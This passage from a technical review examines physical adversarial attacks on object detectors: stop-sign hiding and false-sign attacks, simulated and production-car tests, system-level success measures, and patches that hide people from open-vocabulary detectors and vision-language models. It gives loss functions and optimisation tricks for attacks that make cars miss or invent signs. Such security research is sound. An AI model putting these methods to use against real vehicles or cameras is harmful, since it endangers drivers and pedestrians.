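They printed 11 images on ordinary paper and held them in front of a Tesla Model 3's windscreen cameras. The dashboard displayed a stop sign for 8 of them. They had chosen the 11 for their high detector scores, so the 73% success rate does not apply to typical generated images. The images also worked less reliably at other distances, and a sign on the display does not show that the car would have braked. *MAGIC* (2024) is a later attack based on generated images, which its developers designed in response to practical problems they had using these images in real scenes.

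### What counts as a false detection

The standard for judging a hiding attack is clear, because the object is there and the detector should report it. To judge an appearing attack, researchers must first define when an object counts as "absent", and they have used at least three definitions.

| What the camera sees | Is the object physically there? | Do people see one? | Does the context allow one? |
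|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in an advertisement | No | Yes, if they notice it | No |
| Person projected onto a road | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generated logo on a billboard | No | No, in the researchers' judgement | No |
| Generated "stop sign" reading "hello", on a pole | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Full-size printed stop sign on a pole | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

Nassi and colleagues judge a detection by whether the object is physically present. This criterion suits their purpose, because a car should not brake for a picture, but as a test of the detector it conflicts with the hiding experiments. Eykholt and colleagues' poster and the signs in *ShapeShifter* were printed pictures of stop signs, and the researchers counted a failure to report them as an error. If a detector is supposed to report a printed stop sign, then reporting a clear picture of one cannot automatically be a false positive.

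Context is closer to what a driver has to judge, which is whether a sign applies to the road ahead. Nassi and colleagues included it in GhostBusters, a filter that uses four small networks to check a detected sign's surroundings, surface, brightness and apparent depth. The network for surroundings receives the image with the sign blanked out and estimates whether a sign belongs there. On test images from the same collection as its training images, the complete filter caught 99.4% of projected signs and rejected no real ones. Checking surroundings alone would not be enough, because a phantom projected onto a blank board on a pole is in a plausible place. A rule based on context could also reject a real stop sign in an unusual position, such as one held by a road worker.

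Human judgement is the best of the three standards for claims about the detector itself, because researchers already grade detectors against hand-drawn boxes. By this standard, a detection is false if people shown the same image would not draw such a box. The detector therefore labelled the half-second stop sign correctly, and the fault was in the car, which acted on a picture. Sato and colleagues' blue signs are much better evidence of detector error.

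The standard still depends on what people are asked. Someone shown a red octagon that reads "hello" may say it is not a stop sign, yet slow down for it at a junction. The images with changed text are therefore less clear-cut than the blue ones, even though they give Sato and colleagues their largest gap between people and detectors. Detectors identified the blue images as stop signs just as often, while only 11% of people did.

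## Tests on commercial cars

A car combines detections over time before it brakes. A pattern that hides a stop sign in half the frames might therefore make the car run the sign every time, half the time or never. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and their colleagues tested this in two studies, first with a simulated driving system and then with four production cars. Nearly all the published stop-sign attacks they tried failed.

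### Three attacks in a simulated driving system

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested the hiding patterns from Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE below). They measured how often a detector missed each sign in nine distance ranges, using roadside videos like those described earlier for Zhao and colleagues' pattern. They then applied these miss rates to a simulated car. If a pattern had hidden the sign in 60% of frames in a given range, the program randomly deleted 60% of the car's stop-sign detections in that range.

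The surviving detections went to a tracker, which links them over time and keeps tracking an object through a few missed frames. A planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system then computed where to stop, and standard controllers braked and steered. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, with ten runs at each speed. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

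| Attack | Detector | Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks hid the sign mainly at distances where the car did not yet need to see it. At 30 miles an hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres away, YOLO v3 still detected the sign carrying Zhao and colleagues' pattern in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake. The pattern's high average success rate comes mainly from distances beyond 25 metres.

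The tracker also keeps its record of a sign through scattered misses. With Apollo's settings, it creates a record after four consecutive detections and deletes it only after six consecutive misses. If a detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, independently, the chance that it misses any given six consecutive frames is $0.6^6$, or 4.7%. Another tracker in the study deletes a record only after 40 consecutive misses, and the corresponding chance is about one in a billion.

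On a real road, a pattern that causes a miss in one frame will often cause one in the next, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. The simulation deleted detections independently at random, which makes long runs of misses rarer than they would be on a road, so it may have underestimated the attacks' effect.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. A stopping distance of 15 metres from 30 miles an hour implies hard braking of about 6 metres per second squared. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 miles an hour with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared. The car then ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Stopping from that speed takes about 36 metres with the gentler braking, compared with 20 metres with hard braking, so the car has to recognise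 the sign at a distance where the pattern works well. The comparison does not include a plain sign, which the detector might also have found too late in some runs.

A simulated driving system can mislead in other ways. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, warns that researchers often chain together one detector, one tracker and one prediction program, whereas Apollo and Autoware switch between several algorithms to suit the situation. It also concludes that misdetected signs lead to braking or collisions only in carefully designed scenarios. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that missing an object in some frames does not always cause a driving error, and cites this as a central reason for testing attacks on physical vehicles that react to what they detect.

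### Optimising for the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks choose their training views, in a method they call SysAdv. Existing attacks used expectation over transformation with the sign's size drawn uniformly from some range. A real approach does not produce sizes in equal numbers. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in a camera of focal length $f$ with a width of

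$$s = \frac{Lf}{D}$$

At a constant speed, the car spends the same time in every metre of road. Far away, the sign's apparent size hardly changes from one metre to the next, so many frames show nearly the same small sign. Close up, the size changes quickly and each size appears in few frames. Differentiating $D = Lf/s$ shows that the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$, so SysAdv samples size $s_i$ with probability

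$$p(s_i) = \frac{1/s_i^2}{\sum_k 1/s_k^2}$$

A sign 40 pixels wide is therefore four times as likely to appear in training as one 80 pixels wide.

The method also limits training to a *system-critical range*. The near end is the minimum braking distance, because a car that first detects the sign any closer cannot stop in time. The far end is the greatest distance at which the detector sometimes finds a plain sign. A narrower range makes optimisation easier. In a simulated test of Eykholt and colleagues' attack, training on signs 30 to 100 pixels wide gave an average success rate of 70.5%, compared with 51.9% for 30 to 416 pixels. The wider range produced a pattern that worked in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres but in at most about 6% between 5 and 20 metres.

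The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It omits speeds at which the car also ran the plain sign.

| Attack, detector and speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Critical range only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
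| FTE, YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose much less over the whole approach. For FTE on YOLO v5, for example, it rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, but between 20 and 25 metres from the sign it rose from 11.8% to 93.4%. The car needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 miles an hour, so it ran the sign every time.

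Slow cars are harder to fool because they can stop in a shorter distance, and the patterns work poorly close up. At 25 miles an hour, the new FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and never caused a violation. Adding a total variation penalty raised the success rate at that range to 42.1%, which produced the 10% in the table. However, it cut the success rate between 20 and 25 metres from 93.4% to 23.8%.

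The researchers also tested Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt pattern by pasting it digitally into videos of a pedestrian. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the unchanged pattern, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. So the finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving applies to stop signs, not to people. However, the researchers give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of the collisions may have happened because the detector would have found the person too late even without an attack.

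All the SysAdv patterns were white-box attacks. An attacker also has to estimate the victim's speed and braking distance, because a pattern that works at 35 miles an hour can fail on a car approaching the same sign at 25.

### Four production cars

Researchers can't learn from a simulation which detector a car manufacturer uses or what the car does with the detector's output. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (presented in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same three hiding attacks on four car models from leading US brands. Each car had a traffic sign recognition system, which reads road signs through a camera and shows them to the driver. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers listed five models, including one they had not tested.

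The team chose these attacks because they were the only ones whose developers had shown in physical tests that a hiding pattern transferred to other detectors. The team did not know which detectors the cars used, so every test was a transfer attack. It optimised each attack on YOLO v5 and on Faster R-CNN, and used two types of sign, stop signs and speed limits. Three attacks and two source models gave six combinations for each pairing of car and sign type. The study covered 30 combinations, or five pairings, presumably because not every car reads both types of sign. The team did three drives for each combination and counted the attack as a failure if the car correctly displayed the sign.

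Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded and two succeeded every time. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

The 51.6% and 6.67% averages measure different things. The first is the mean of three shares of frames or images, 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%. The lowest is the outdoor result for Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on Faster R-CNN, and the highest, for FTE, makes up more than half of the sum. The 6.67% is the share of complete drives in which the car did not show the sign. A pattern could hide a sign in half of all frames and still fail on every drive, so a large drop was likely even if the cars' detectors were no harder to fool.

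Three runs also give little information about any one combination. A pattern with a true success rate as high as 63% would still fail three times in a row about one time in 20. But the 28 failing combinations add up to 84 drives without a success, which is strong evidence that these attacks rarely work on such cars. The two combinations that worked are just as important to owners of the affected car, because its sign recognition failed in all six drives. The researchers conclude that some commercial systems are more vulnerable than the detectors used in academic studies, but that an attack that works on one car or sign does not generalise to others. This also limits what can be concluded from the earlier *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which reported success against a commercial system.

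### Cars that remember a sign

While looking for the cause of the low success rates, the team found that some cars remember where a sign stands. They tested this without any adversarial pattern:

1. They showed a stop sign to the stationary car for one second.
2. They hid the sign and waited for 60 seconds.
3. They drove the car past the place where the sign had been, and watched the display.

Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed it. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this *spatial memorization* because the car stores the sign's type and location. It is much more persistent than the trackers in the 2023 simulation, which drop an object after a fixed number of consecutive missed frames, at most 40. Sixty seconds at 20 frames a second is 1,200 frames.

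It is useful for a car to remember signs, because a lorry may block the camera's view and a stop sign often leaves the frame before the car reaches the stop line. With this memory, a hiding pattern has to keep the sign out of memory during the whole approach, and it fails if the car detects the sign for long enough even once. An appearing pattern only has to get a false sign into memory once, and it doesn't matter if the car stops detecting the sign after that.

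A stored map can serve the same purpose as memory, and the attacker cannot prevent the car from forming it. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, did not pursue hiding attacks on traffic lights because a car with a map of the lights would detect that one was missing. They instead designed patches to go under a red light that would make the detector report it as green. With a single YOLO model and a mobile traffic light, patches 60 and 75 centimetres wide suppressed the red detections at every distance tested. They found the attack more difficult on a research car driving itself past real traffic lights, because the car combined two camera streams, several frames and a map.

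### Measuring success over a whole approach

The usual success rate is an average over frames, so it does not account for the car's memory of signs it has already detected. Suppose a pattern never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half, for an average of 50%. A hiding attack with these rates always fails because the car memorises the sign in the first half, but an appearing attack always succeeds.

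Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore proposed two measures. Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector can find the plain sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. The car travels $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

memory segments. At 30 miles an hour, with a detection distance of 30 metres and a memorising time of half a second, each segment is 6.7 metres long and $m$ is about 4.5.

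Let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in segment $j$. Hiding must succeed in every segment, so its probability is the product of the rates. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its probability is 1 minus the product of the failure rates:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

If an attack has a success rate of 0.5 in each of five segments, hiding succeeds overall with probability $0.5^5$, about 3%, and appearing with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, about 97%. With two segments, the probabilities are 25% and 75%. The researchers consider two to five segments realistic because a sign is normally in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars they tested memorised it within one second.

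Published rates usually cover fixed distance ranges, such as 5 metres each, which do not line up with memory segments. If there are $n$ equal ranges with rates $f_i$, each contains $m/n$ memory segments, and the formulas become

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{m/n}$$

If one memory segment covers several ranges, the researchers use the average of their rates.

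The researchers printed the patterns, measured the rates outdoors, and calculated both measures for stop signs. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors not used in the optimisation.

| Attack | White-box, by frame | White-box, system level | Transfer, by frame | Transfer, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Hiding, Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
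| Hiding, FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| Appearing, Zhao and colleagues | 29.1% | 87.6% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

In the white-box test, Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack looks three times as effective as their appearing attack when success is counted by frame, but the appearing attack is about twice as effective at the system level. In transfer tests, the hiding attack's average success rate is 39.1% by frame and 12.6% at the system level. The system-level figure is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars.

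Another advantage of the product is that it removes most of the credit for signs the detector would have missed anyway. The rates behind the 56.8% are identical to those from the 2023 roadside test on YOLO v2, which included a plain sign. YOLO v2 never found the plain sign beyond 20 metres, and missed it in an average of 49.6% of frames over the same six ranges. The pattern therefore seems only 7 percentage points better than no pattern when misses are averaged by frame. But YOLO v2 always found the plain sign within 10 metres, so the plain sign's system-level score is zero.

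The system-level score is only as reliable as the rates used to calculate it. In the 2023 test, Zhao and colleagues' pattern did not hide the sign from YOLO v3 in any frame between 5 and 15 metres. The 2025 figures for the same attack and type of detector are 56.6% at 5 to 10 metres and 82.0% at 10 to 15 metres. With the 2023 rates, the system-level score would have been zero instead of 45.1%. A different copy of the detector or a new version of the pattern could explain the difference in rates.

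The scores also depend on $t$, the time a car needs to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly. The researchers averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour and memorising times from 0.05 seconds (a single frame) to one second, so the 45.1% combines results for very different possible cars. For Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack at 30 miles an hour, the printed formula gives 70% if the car needs a full second to memorise the sign, 50% if it needs half a second, and 3% if it needs a tenth.

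### Is hiding always harder than creating?

Wang, Xie and colleagues present as a theorem that, if both attacks have the same rate in each range, SysAA is always at least as large as SysHA. Their printed proof has a gap. It rewrites SysAA as a sum over all the combinations of ranges in which the attack succeeds at least once. That works only if the terms for all combinations, including the one with no success, add up to 1. With $k = m/n$ as the exponent, they add up to

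$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_i^{\,k} + (1 - f_i)^k\big)$$

This equals 1 when $k = 1$, but generally not for other values of $k$. For one range with a rate of 0.5 and $k = 2$, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The result can still be proved in another way. The theorem is equivalent to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} + \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{m/n} \le 1$$

Let $a$ be the average of the $f_i$. The AM-GM inequality gives $\prod f_i^{1/n} \le a$ and $\prod (1 - f_i)^{1/n} \le 1 - a$. Raising both to the power $m$ and adding shows that the left-hand side is at most $a^m + (1-a)^m$. Since $a$ and $1-a$ lie between 0 and 1 and $m \ge 1$, we have $a^m \le a$ and $(1-a)^m \le 1-a$, so the sum is at most $a + (1 - a) = 1$.

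The last step requires $m \ge 1$, meaning that the approach contains at least one full memory segment. With $m = 0.5$ and a rate of 0.5, the formulas give 71% for hiding and 29% for appearing, so "always" is too strong. This exception matters little in practice, because the car passes the sign before having time to memorise it. At 35 miles an hour with a memorising time of one second, the exception would apply only if the detector first found the sign within about 16 metres.

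The product rule assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. On a road, the pattern, light and detector stay the same through the whole approach, so success in one segment probably makes success in the next more likely. In the extreme case, a pattern with a success rate of 0.5 per segment works in all five segments on half the drives and in none on the other half. Hiding and appearing would then each succeed 50% of the time, instead of the 3% and 97% that the product rule gives. The car tests look closer to this extreme, since every combination either always worked or never did.

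If hiding and appearing attacks have equal success rates in each segment, hiding still cannot be easier, even if the segments are not independent, because an attack that succeeds in every segment has also succeeded in at least one. Independence does affect the size of the gap. The researchers calculate a difference of 93.8 points for five segments, which is close to the largest possible for a rate of 0.5.

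Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks on the cars. The one car without it resisted every attack, and both successful combinations were on cars with it. One car is a small sample, but if memory were the main defence, one would expect the opposite. Many of the attacks may have failed because they transferred poorly to the cars' unknown detectors.

The way the team counted successes may explain other failures. The team counted a hiding attack as a failure if the car's display showed the sign at any moment during the drive, whether or not the car remembered the sign afterwards. The attack therefore had to hide the sign throughout the approach, even from a car with no memory, so a low success rate alone is not evidence that a car remembers signs. The evidence for memory comes from the test in which the team showed the sign and then removed it.

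SysHA is too strict for predicting whether a car will stop, because it counts an attack as failed even if the car first recognises the sign at 3 metres. In the 2023 simulation, recognition inside the braking distance counted as too late. With Eykholt and colleagues' pattern on YOLO v2, a speed of 25 miles an hour and a memorising time of one second, the formula gives 11% for the whole approach. Leaving out the last 10 metres, roughly the braking distance, raises this to 43%. A shorter memorising time lowers both figures sharply. In the 2023 simulation, where the tracker could register a sign within a few frames, the same pattern caused no violations at that speed.

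### False signs on production cars

The 2025 tests on cars covered only hiding attacks. In a statement about the study, UC Irvine (2025) quoted lead author Ningfei Wang as saying that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The team predicted this for the cars in the study from the memory test and the formula, but had not driven them past a false sign. The university also said that stickers can cause cars to speed or brake suddenly, but the tests measured success by what the car displayed.

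*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested appearing attacks on two production cars. Its method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image generator, as Sato and colleagues did, but also optimises the image against a detector. The loss combines a detection term with one that keeps recognisable features of the real sign, such as the word "STOP", out of the image. Without the detection term, the success rate for stop signs in digital tests fell to 0.9%.

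One of the cars could not read stop signs, so the team tested it with images designed to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign and tested the other car with images designed to pass for a "Children Crossing" sign. They put the image either in front of the car or to the side and drove past it ten times in each set-up, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After every run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign remembered from one run would not count as a success in the next. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

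That rate is far above the 6.67% for hiding, which fits the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks more. But the two studies used different cars, signs and patterns, and DiffSign's images also transferred well between detectors without help from memory. Stop-sign images printed as posters 60 centimetres square fooled six detectors in 64% to 100% of frames, though none of the six had been used to make the images. Ma and colleagues do not describe a control test in which the cars drove past an ordinary picture. In their survey of 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign when shown the images, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

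A false stop sign does not always make a car brake. Ma and colleagues ran each attack ten times in simulation. The car stopped every time for DiffSign's false stop sign, but never for Zhao and colleagues' poster or for images made by Sato and colleagues' method. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range. In a physical test, YOLO v3 recognised Zhao and colleagues' poster only within about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react, while DiffSign's image worked from 30 metres. Poor transfer between detectors may also have contributed, because in digital tests the poster fooled YOLO v3 in 98.6% of cases but seven other detectors in at most 20.4%.

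SysAA scores a false sign the same whether it appears at 5 metres or 25, so it doesn't reflect this difference. This can affect how researchers assess a design, such as Zhao and colleagues' nested pattern, which combines a small pattern for close views with a large one for distant views. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added the nested pattern to an appearing attack based on Eykholt and colleagues' method, the average success rate by frame rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, and they concluded that the benefit was almost negligible at the system level. Yet the nested pattern raised the success rate from 64.7% to 100% at 10 to 15 metres and from 66.9% to 88.3% at 15 to 20 metres, the distances at which a car travelling at 30 miles an hour would have to start braking for a stop sign.

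## Open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models

Most detectors in these experiments recognise a fixed list of classes chosen before training. Newer models search for whatever a user describes in words, such as "person" or "red Ford Mustang". Some of them output the object's position as text without a confidence score, so a patch can't hide the object by pushing its score below a threshold. An attacker needs a different loss function to hide an object from these models, and the attack may move the box instead of removing it.

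### Matching regions to words, and writing boxes as text

An *open-vocabulary detector* takes a picture and a text prompt that lists the objects to find, such as "cat. dog. horse." *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2025) describes one such model, Grounding DINO, which encodes the picture and the prompt as numerical features, uses the text to select candidate regions, and compares each region with the words. The similarity between a region and "cat" determines the detection confidence for a cat, and the model reports the region if that confidence exceeds a threshold. Raj and Arora's own attack plants a hidden weakness in the model while somebody adapts it to a new task. A patch attack doesn't change the model, but it can hide an object by lowering the similarity between the word for it in the prompt and every region that matches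 the object.

A *vision-language model* is a language model that also accepts pictures. When asked to locate a person, it writes the coordinates of a box around them one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. A model that numbers positions from 0 to 1000 might write "[410, 180, 590, 940]" for a box spanning 41% to 59% of the picture's width and 18% to 94% of its height.

*Gated* vision-language models, such as PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3, begin each box with a special token and can't produce a box without it. *Free-text* models, such as Qwen3-VL, MiniCPM-V and LFM2.5-VL, write the coordinates as ordinary text.

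### Three versions of the hiding loss

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, trained patches to hide people from all these types of model. They adapted the non-printability score and total variation from Thys and colleagues, and used a different detection term for each type:

$$L_s = \begin{cases} \max_k z_k & \text{fixed-class detector} \\ \max_k \operatorname{sim}(r_k, t) & \text{open-vocabulary detector} \\ \log p(b \mid q) & \text{vision-language model} \end{cases}$$

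Here $z_k$ is the "person" confidence of candidate $k$, $\operatorname{sim}(r_k, t)$ is the similarity between region $k$ and the word "person", and $p(b \mid q)$ is the probability that the model outputs the box-opening token $b$ given the prompt $q$.

The top two lines are the familiar maximum over all candidates, while the third concerns a single token. In these tests, the models always output the most probable next token, so the box disappears as soon as another token becomes more probable than $b$. For example, the model outputs a box if $b$ has a probability of 0.45 and the next most probable token has 0.40, but not if $b$ has 0.35 and another token has 0.38. The score needed for a detection therefore varies from picture to picture, and the system's owner has no fixed threshold to lower.

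Because of the logarithm, the loss keeps falling after the box has gone. Lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the loss by 4.6, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.3 on another picture, which might remove a box, reduces it by only 1.1. The optimiser can therefore reduce the loss more on pictures where the patch already works. Wu and colleagues' loss for clothing avoids this by ignoring scores below a cut-off.

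The formula doesn't fit free-text models, which have no opening token. Liang and colleagues also describe the patches as suppressing "the bounding box tokens", so for free-text models the loss probably covers the coordinates. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, had used a loss of this kind against MiniGPT-v2, which also writes coordinates as text. With $b_1, \dots, b_L$ for the tokens of the correct box and $\hat{x}$ for the altered picture, it is

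$$\min_{\hat{x}} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(b_j \mid b_1, \dots, b_{j-1}, \hat{x}, q)$$

The attack made faint changes to the whole image, computed separately for each image, instead of adding a patch. It lowered the share of objects that MiniGPT-v2 located correctly from 81% to 39%, averaged over eight test sets. (The paper's text gives 33.90%, but the figures in its table average 38.90%.) Another attack, which ignored the text and only pushed the image encoder's output away from its original value, lowered the share further, to 23%.

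A possible reason is that the probability of the exact text can fall sharply while the box barely moves. If the model's most likely value for the left edge changes from 410 to 409, the probability of the correct text may fall by a factor of 90, which lowers the loss by 4.5, but the edge moves by only a thousandth of the picture's width. Free-text models may therefore resist these attacks partly because the loss is a poor measure of how far the box has moved, and an attacker who used a loss based on the distance between boxes might do better.

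### Eleven models and a grey control

Liang and colleagues compared three fixed-class detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five vision-language models with at most 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot or a camera. They trained one patch for each model on 1,324 photographs, each showing exactly one person. They pasted the patch on the middle of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, then rotated it by up to 20 degrees and varied its brightness by up to 10%.

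They tested the patches on 331 other photographs from the same collections and on 999 street images recorded by Waymo's cars. A model counted as finding the person if one of its boxes had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true box. The detection threshold was 0.5 for fixed-class detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. Raising the threshold increased the attack's success on all six models.

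The study measures *conditional attack success*. Let $G$ be the set of images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size and position. With $f_i = 1$ if the model misses the person in image $i$ when the adversarial patch replaces the grey one, and 0 otherwise, the measure is

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 people behind the grey patch, and the adversarial patch hides 40 of those 80 as well as the other 20. The ordinary success rate is 60%, which is too high because it includes 20 people whom the grey patch also hid. Subtracting the grey patch's 20% gives 40%, which is too low because only 80 people were left for the pattern to hide. The conditional success rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

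The control matters most for precise models, which draw tight boxes around the body. A tight box can lose much of its overlap when something covers the middle of the person, while a loose box may still overlap enough to pass. A comparison without the control would therefore penalise a model for its precision. Shrestha and colleagues take a similar precaution with their aerial decals, comparing each target with its own control of the same size.

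However, conditional success can be above zero even for a harmless pattern. The set $G$ contains every image in which the model found the person behind the grey patch, including those in which it only just did. If the patch had random colours instead, the model would probably miss some of those people. The study did not test a random patch, so it does not show how large this effect is.

### How often the patches worked

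The table gives conditional success on the 331 photographs and divides it into three types of failure. "Box on the patch" means the model's box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the patch, and "box elsewhere" covers boxes that match neither the person nor the patch. Liang and colleagues call the three types omission, substitution and displacement.

| Model | Type | Success | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
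|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed classes | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | Fixed classes | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0% | 3.1% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed classes | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Open vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | Open vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
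| InternVL3-2B | Gated | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Gated | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Free text | 20.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Free text | 14.3% | 0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Free text | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

Replacing a detector with a vision-language model is not enough alone to protect against patches. The two gated models were about as vulnerable as Grounding DINO, and YOLO-World was more resistant than three of the five vision-language models. However, there was only one patch per model, so a model could also appear resistant because the optimiser found a mediocre pattern, as it sometimes did in earlier experiments.

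The free-text models almost always produced a box. A patch can make a gated model omit the box by suppressing one token, but a free-text model has no such token, so the patch can only misplace the box. To succeed, it must move the box far enough that its IoU with the person falls below 0.5.

Under a stricter standard, the same small shifts count as detection failures. When Liang and colleagues required an IoU of 0.9, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, still with no missing boxes. A box of the right size fails that standard if it is shifted sideways by just over 5% of its width. Most of these boxes must therefore still have covered much of the person. The success rate rose much less on the gated models, to 68.6% for PaliGemma and 62.8% for InternVL3, because missing boxes already counted as failures under the looser standard.

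Liang and colleagues suggest that boxes land on the patch in models where neither a threshold nor an opening token can suppress the box. This doesn't explain Grounding DINO, which has a threshold. Its larger version still put the box on the patch in 10.7% of the images in which it had found the person behind the grey patch. The attack's loss is designed to lower the highest "person" similarity anywhere in the picture, including on the patch, so a box there means that the optimisation only partly succeeded.

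### Which failure is worse?

According to Liang and colleagues, a missing box is the least dangerous failure, because the rest of the system can detect that the model has returned nothing. A misplaced box looks like any other detection. If the system estimates distance from box height, a box on the patch would also give a false distance. For a person three times as tall as they are wide, the patch is one sixth of the person's height, so the estimate would be six times the true distance.

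The argument works when the object's presence is already given, as when someone tells a robot to fetch a particular cup. A surveillance camera has no such information, and an empty output is also correct for an empty room. If the camera only has to raise an alarm, a box in the wrong place is enough. By that standard, the patch never succeeded against Qwen3-VL-2B, and its success rate against Grounding DINO Base drops from 54.9% to 29.9%. This agrees with Xiang and Mittal's view that missing an object is usually worse than misreporting it.

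Liang and colleagues say that a free-text model writes coordinates whether or not the target is visible. If so, it may report a person in an empty room without any attack, which would make it of little use as an alarm. They did not measure this, because every picture in their tests contained a person.

### Street images

Waymo's street images were not used to train the patches, and on these images the patches' effect increased in some cases and decreased in others. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

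| Model | Found with no patch | Success | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 74.5% | 86.1% | 81.5% | 0% | 4.6% |
| YOLO26s | 75.5% | 38.7% | 31.0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 89.8% | 62.1% | 8.8% | 16.6% | 36.7% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 90.7% | 40.2% | 1.4% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | 27.6% | 35.4% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 29.5% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 86.7% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
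| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3% | 39.7% | 0% | 0.9% | 38.8% |

The fixed-class detectors still failed mainly by outputting no box. Grounding DINO and InternVL3 had mostly failed that way on ordinary photographs, but now they mostly put the box in the wrong place. The evidence is strongest for Grounding DINO, because both versions found about 90% of the pedestrians without a patch.

InternVL3 found only 27.6% of pedestrians without a patch, or about 276. It found 305 when they wore the grey patch, so a blank square on the chest seems to have helped it. Such an erratic model may place its box differently after almost any change to the picture, and conditioning on the grey patch can't remove that effect. Its increase in misplaced boxes is therefore weak evidence about the adversarial pattern. On PaliGemma, the main change was that the patch largely stopped working.

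### A patch trained on one prompt

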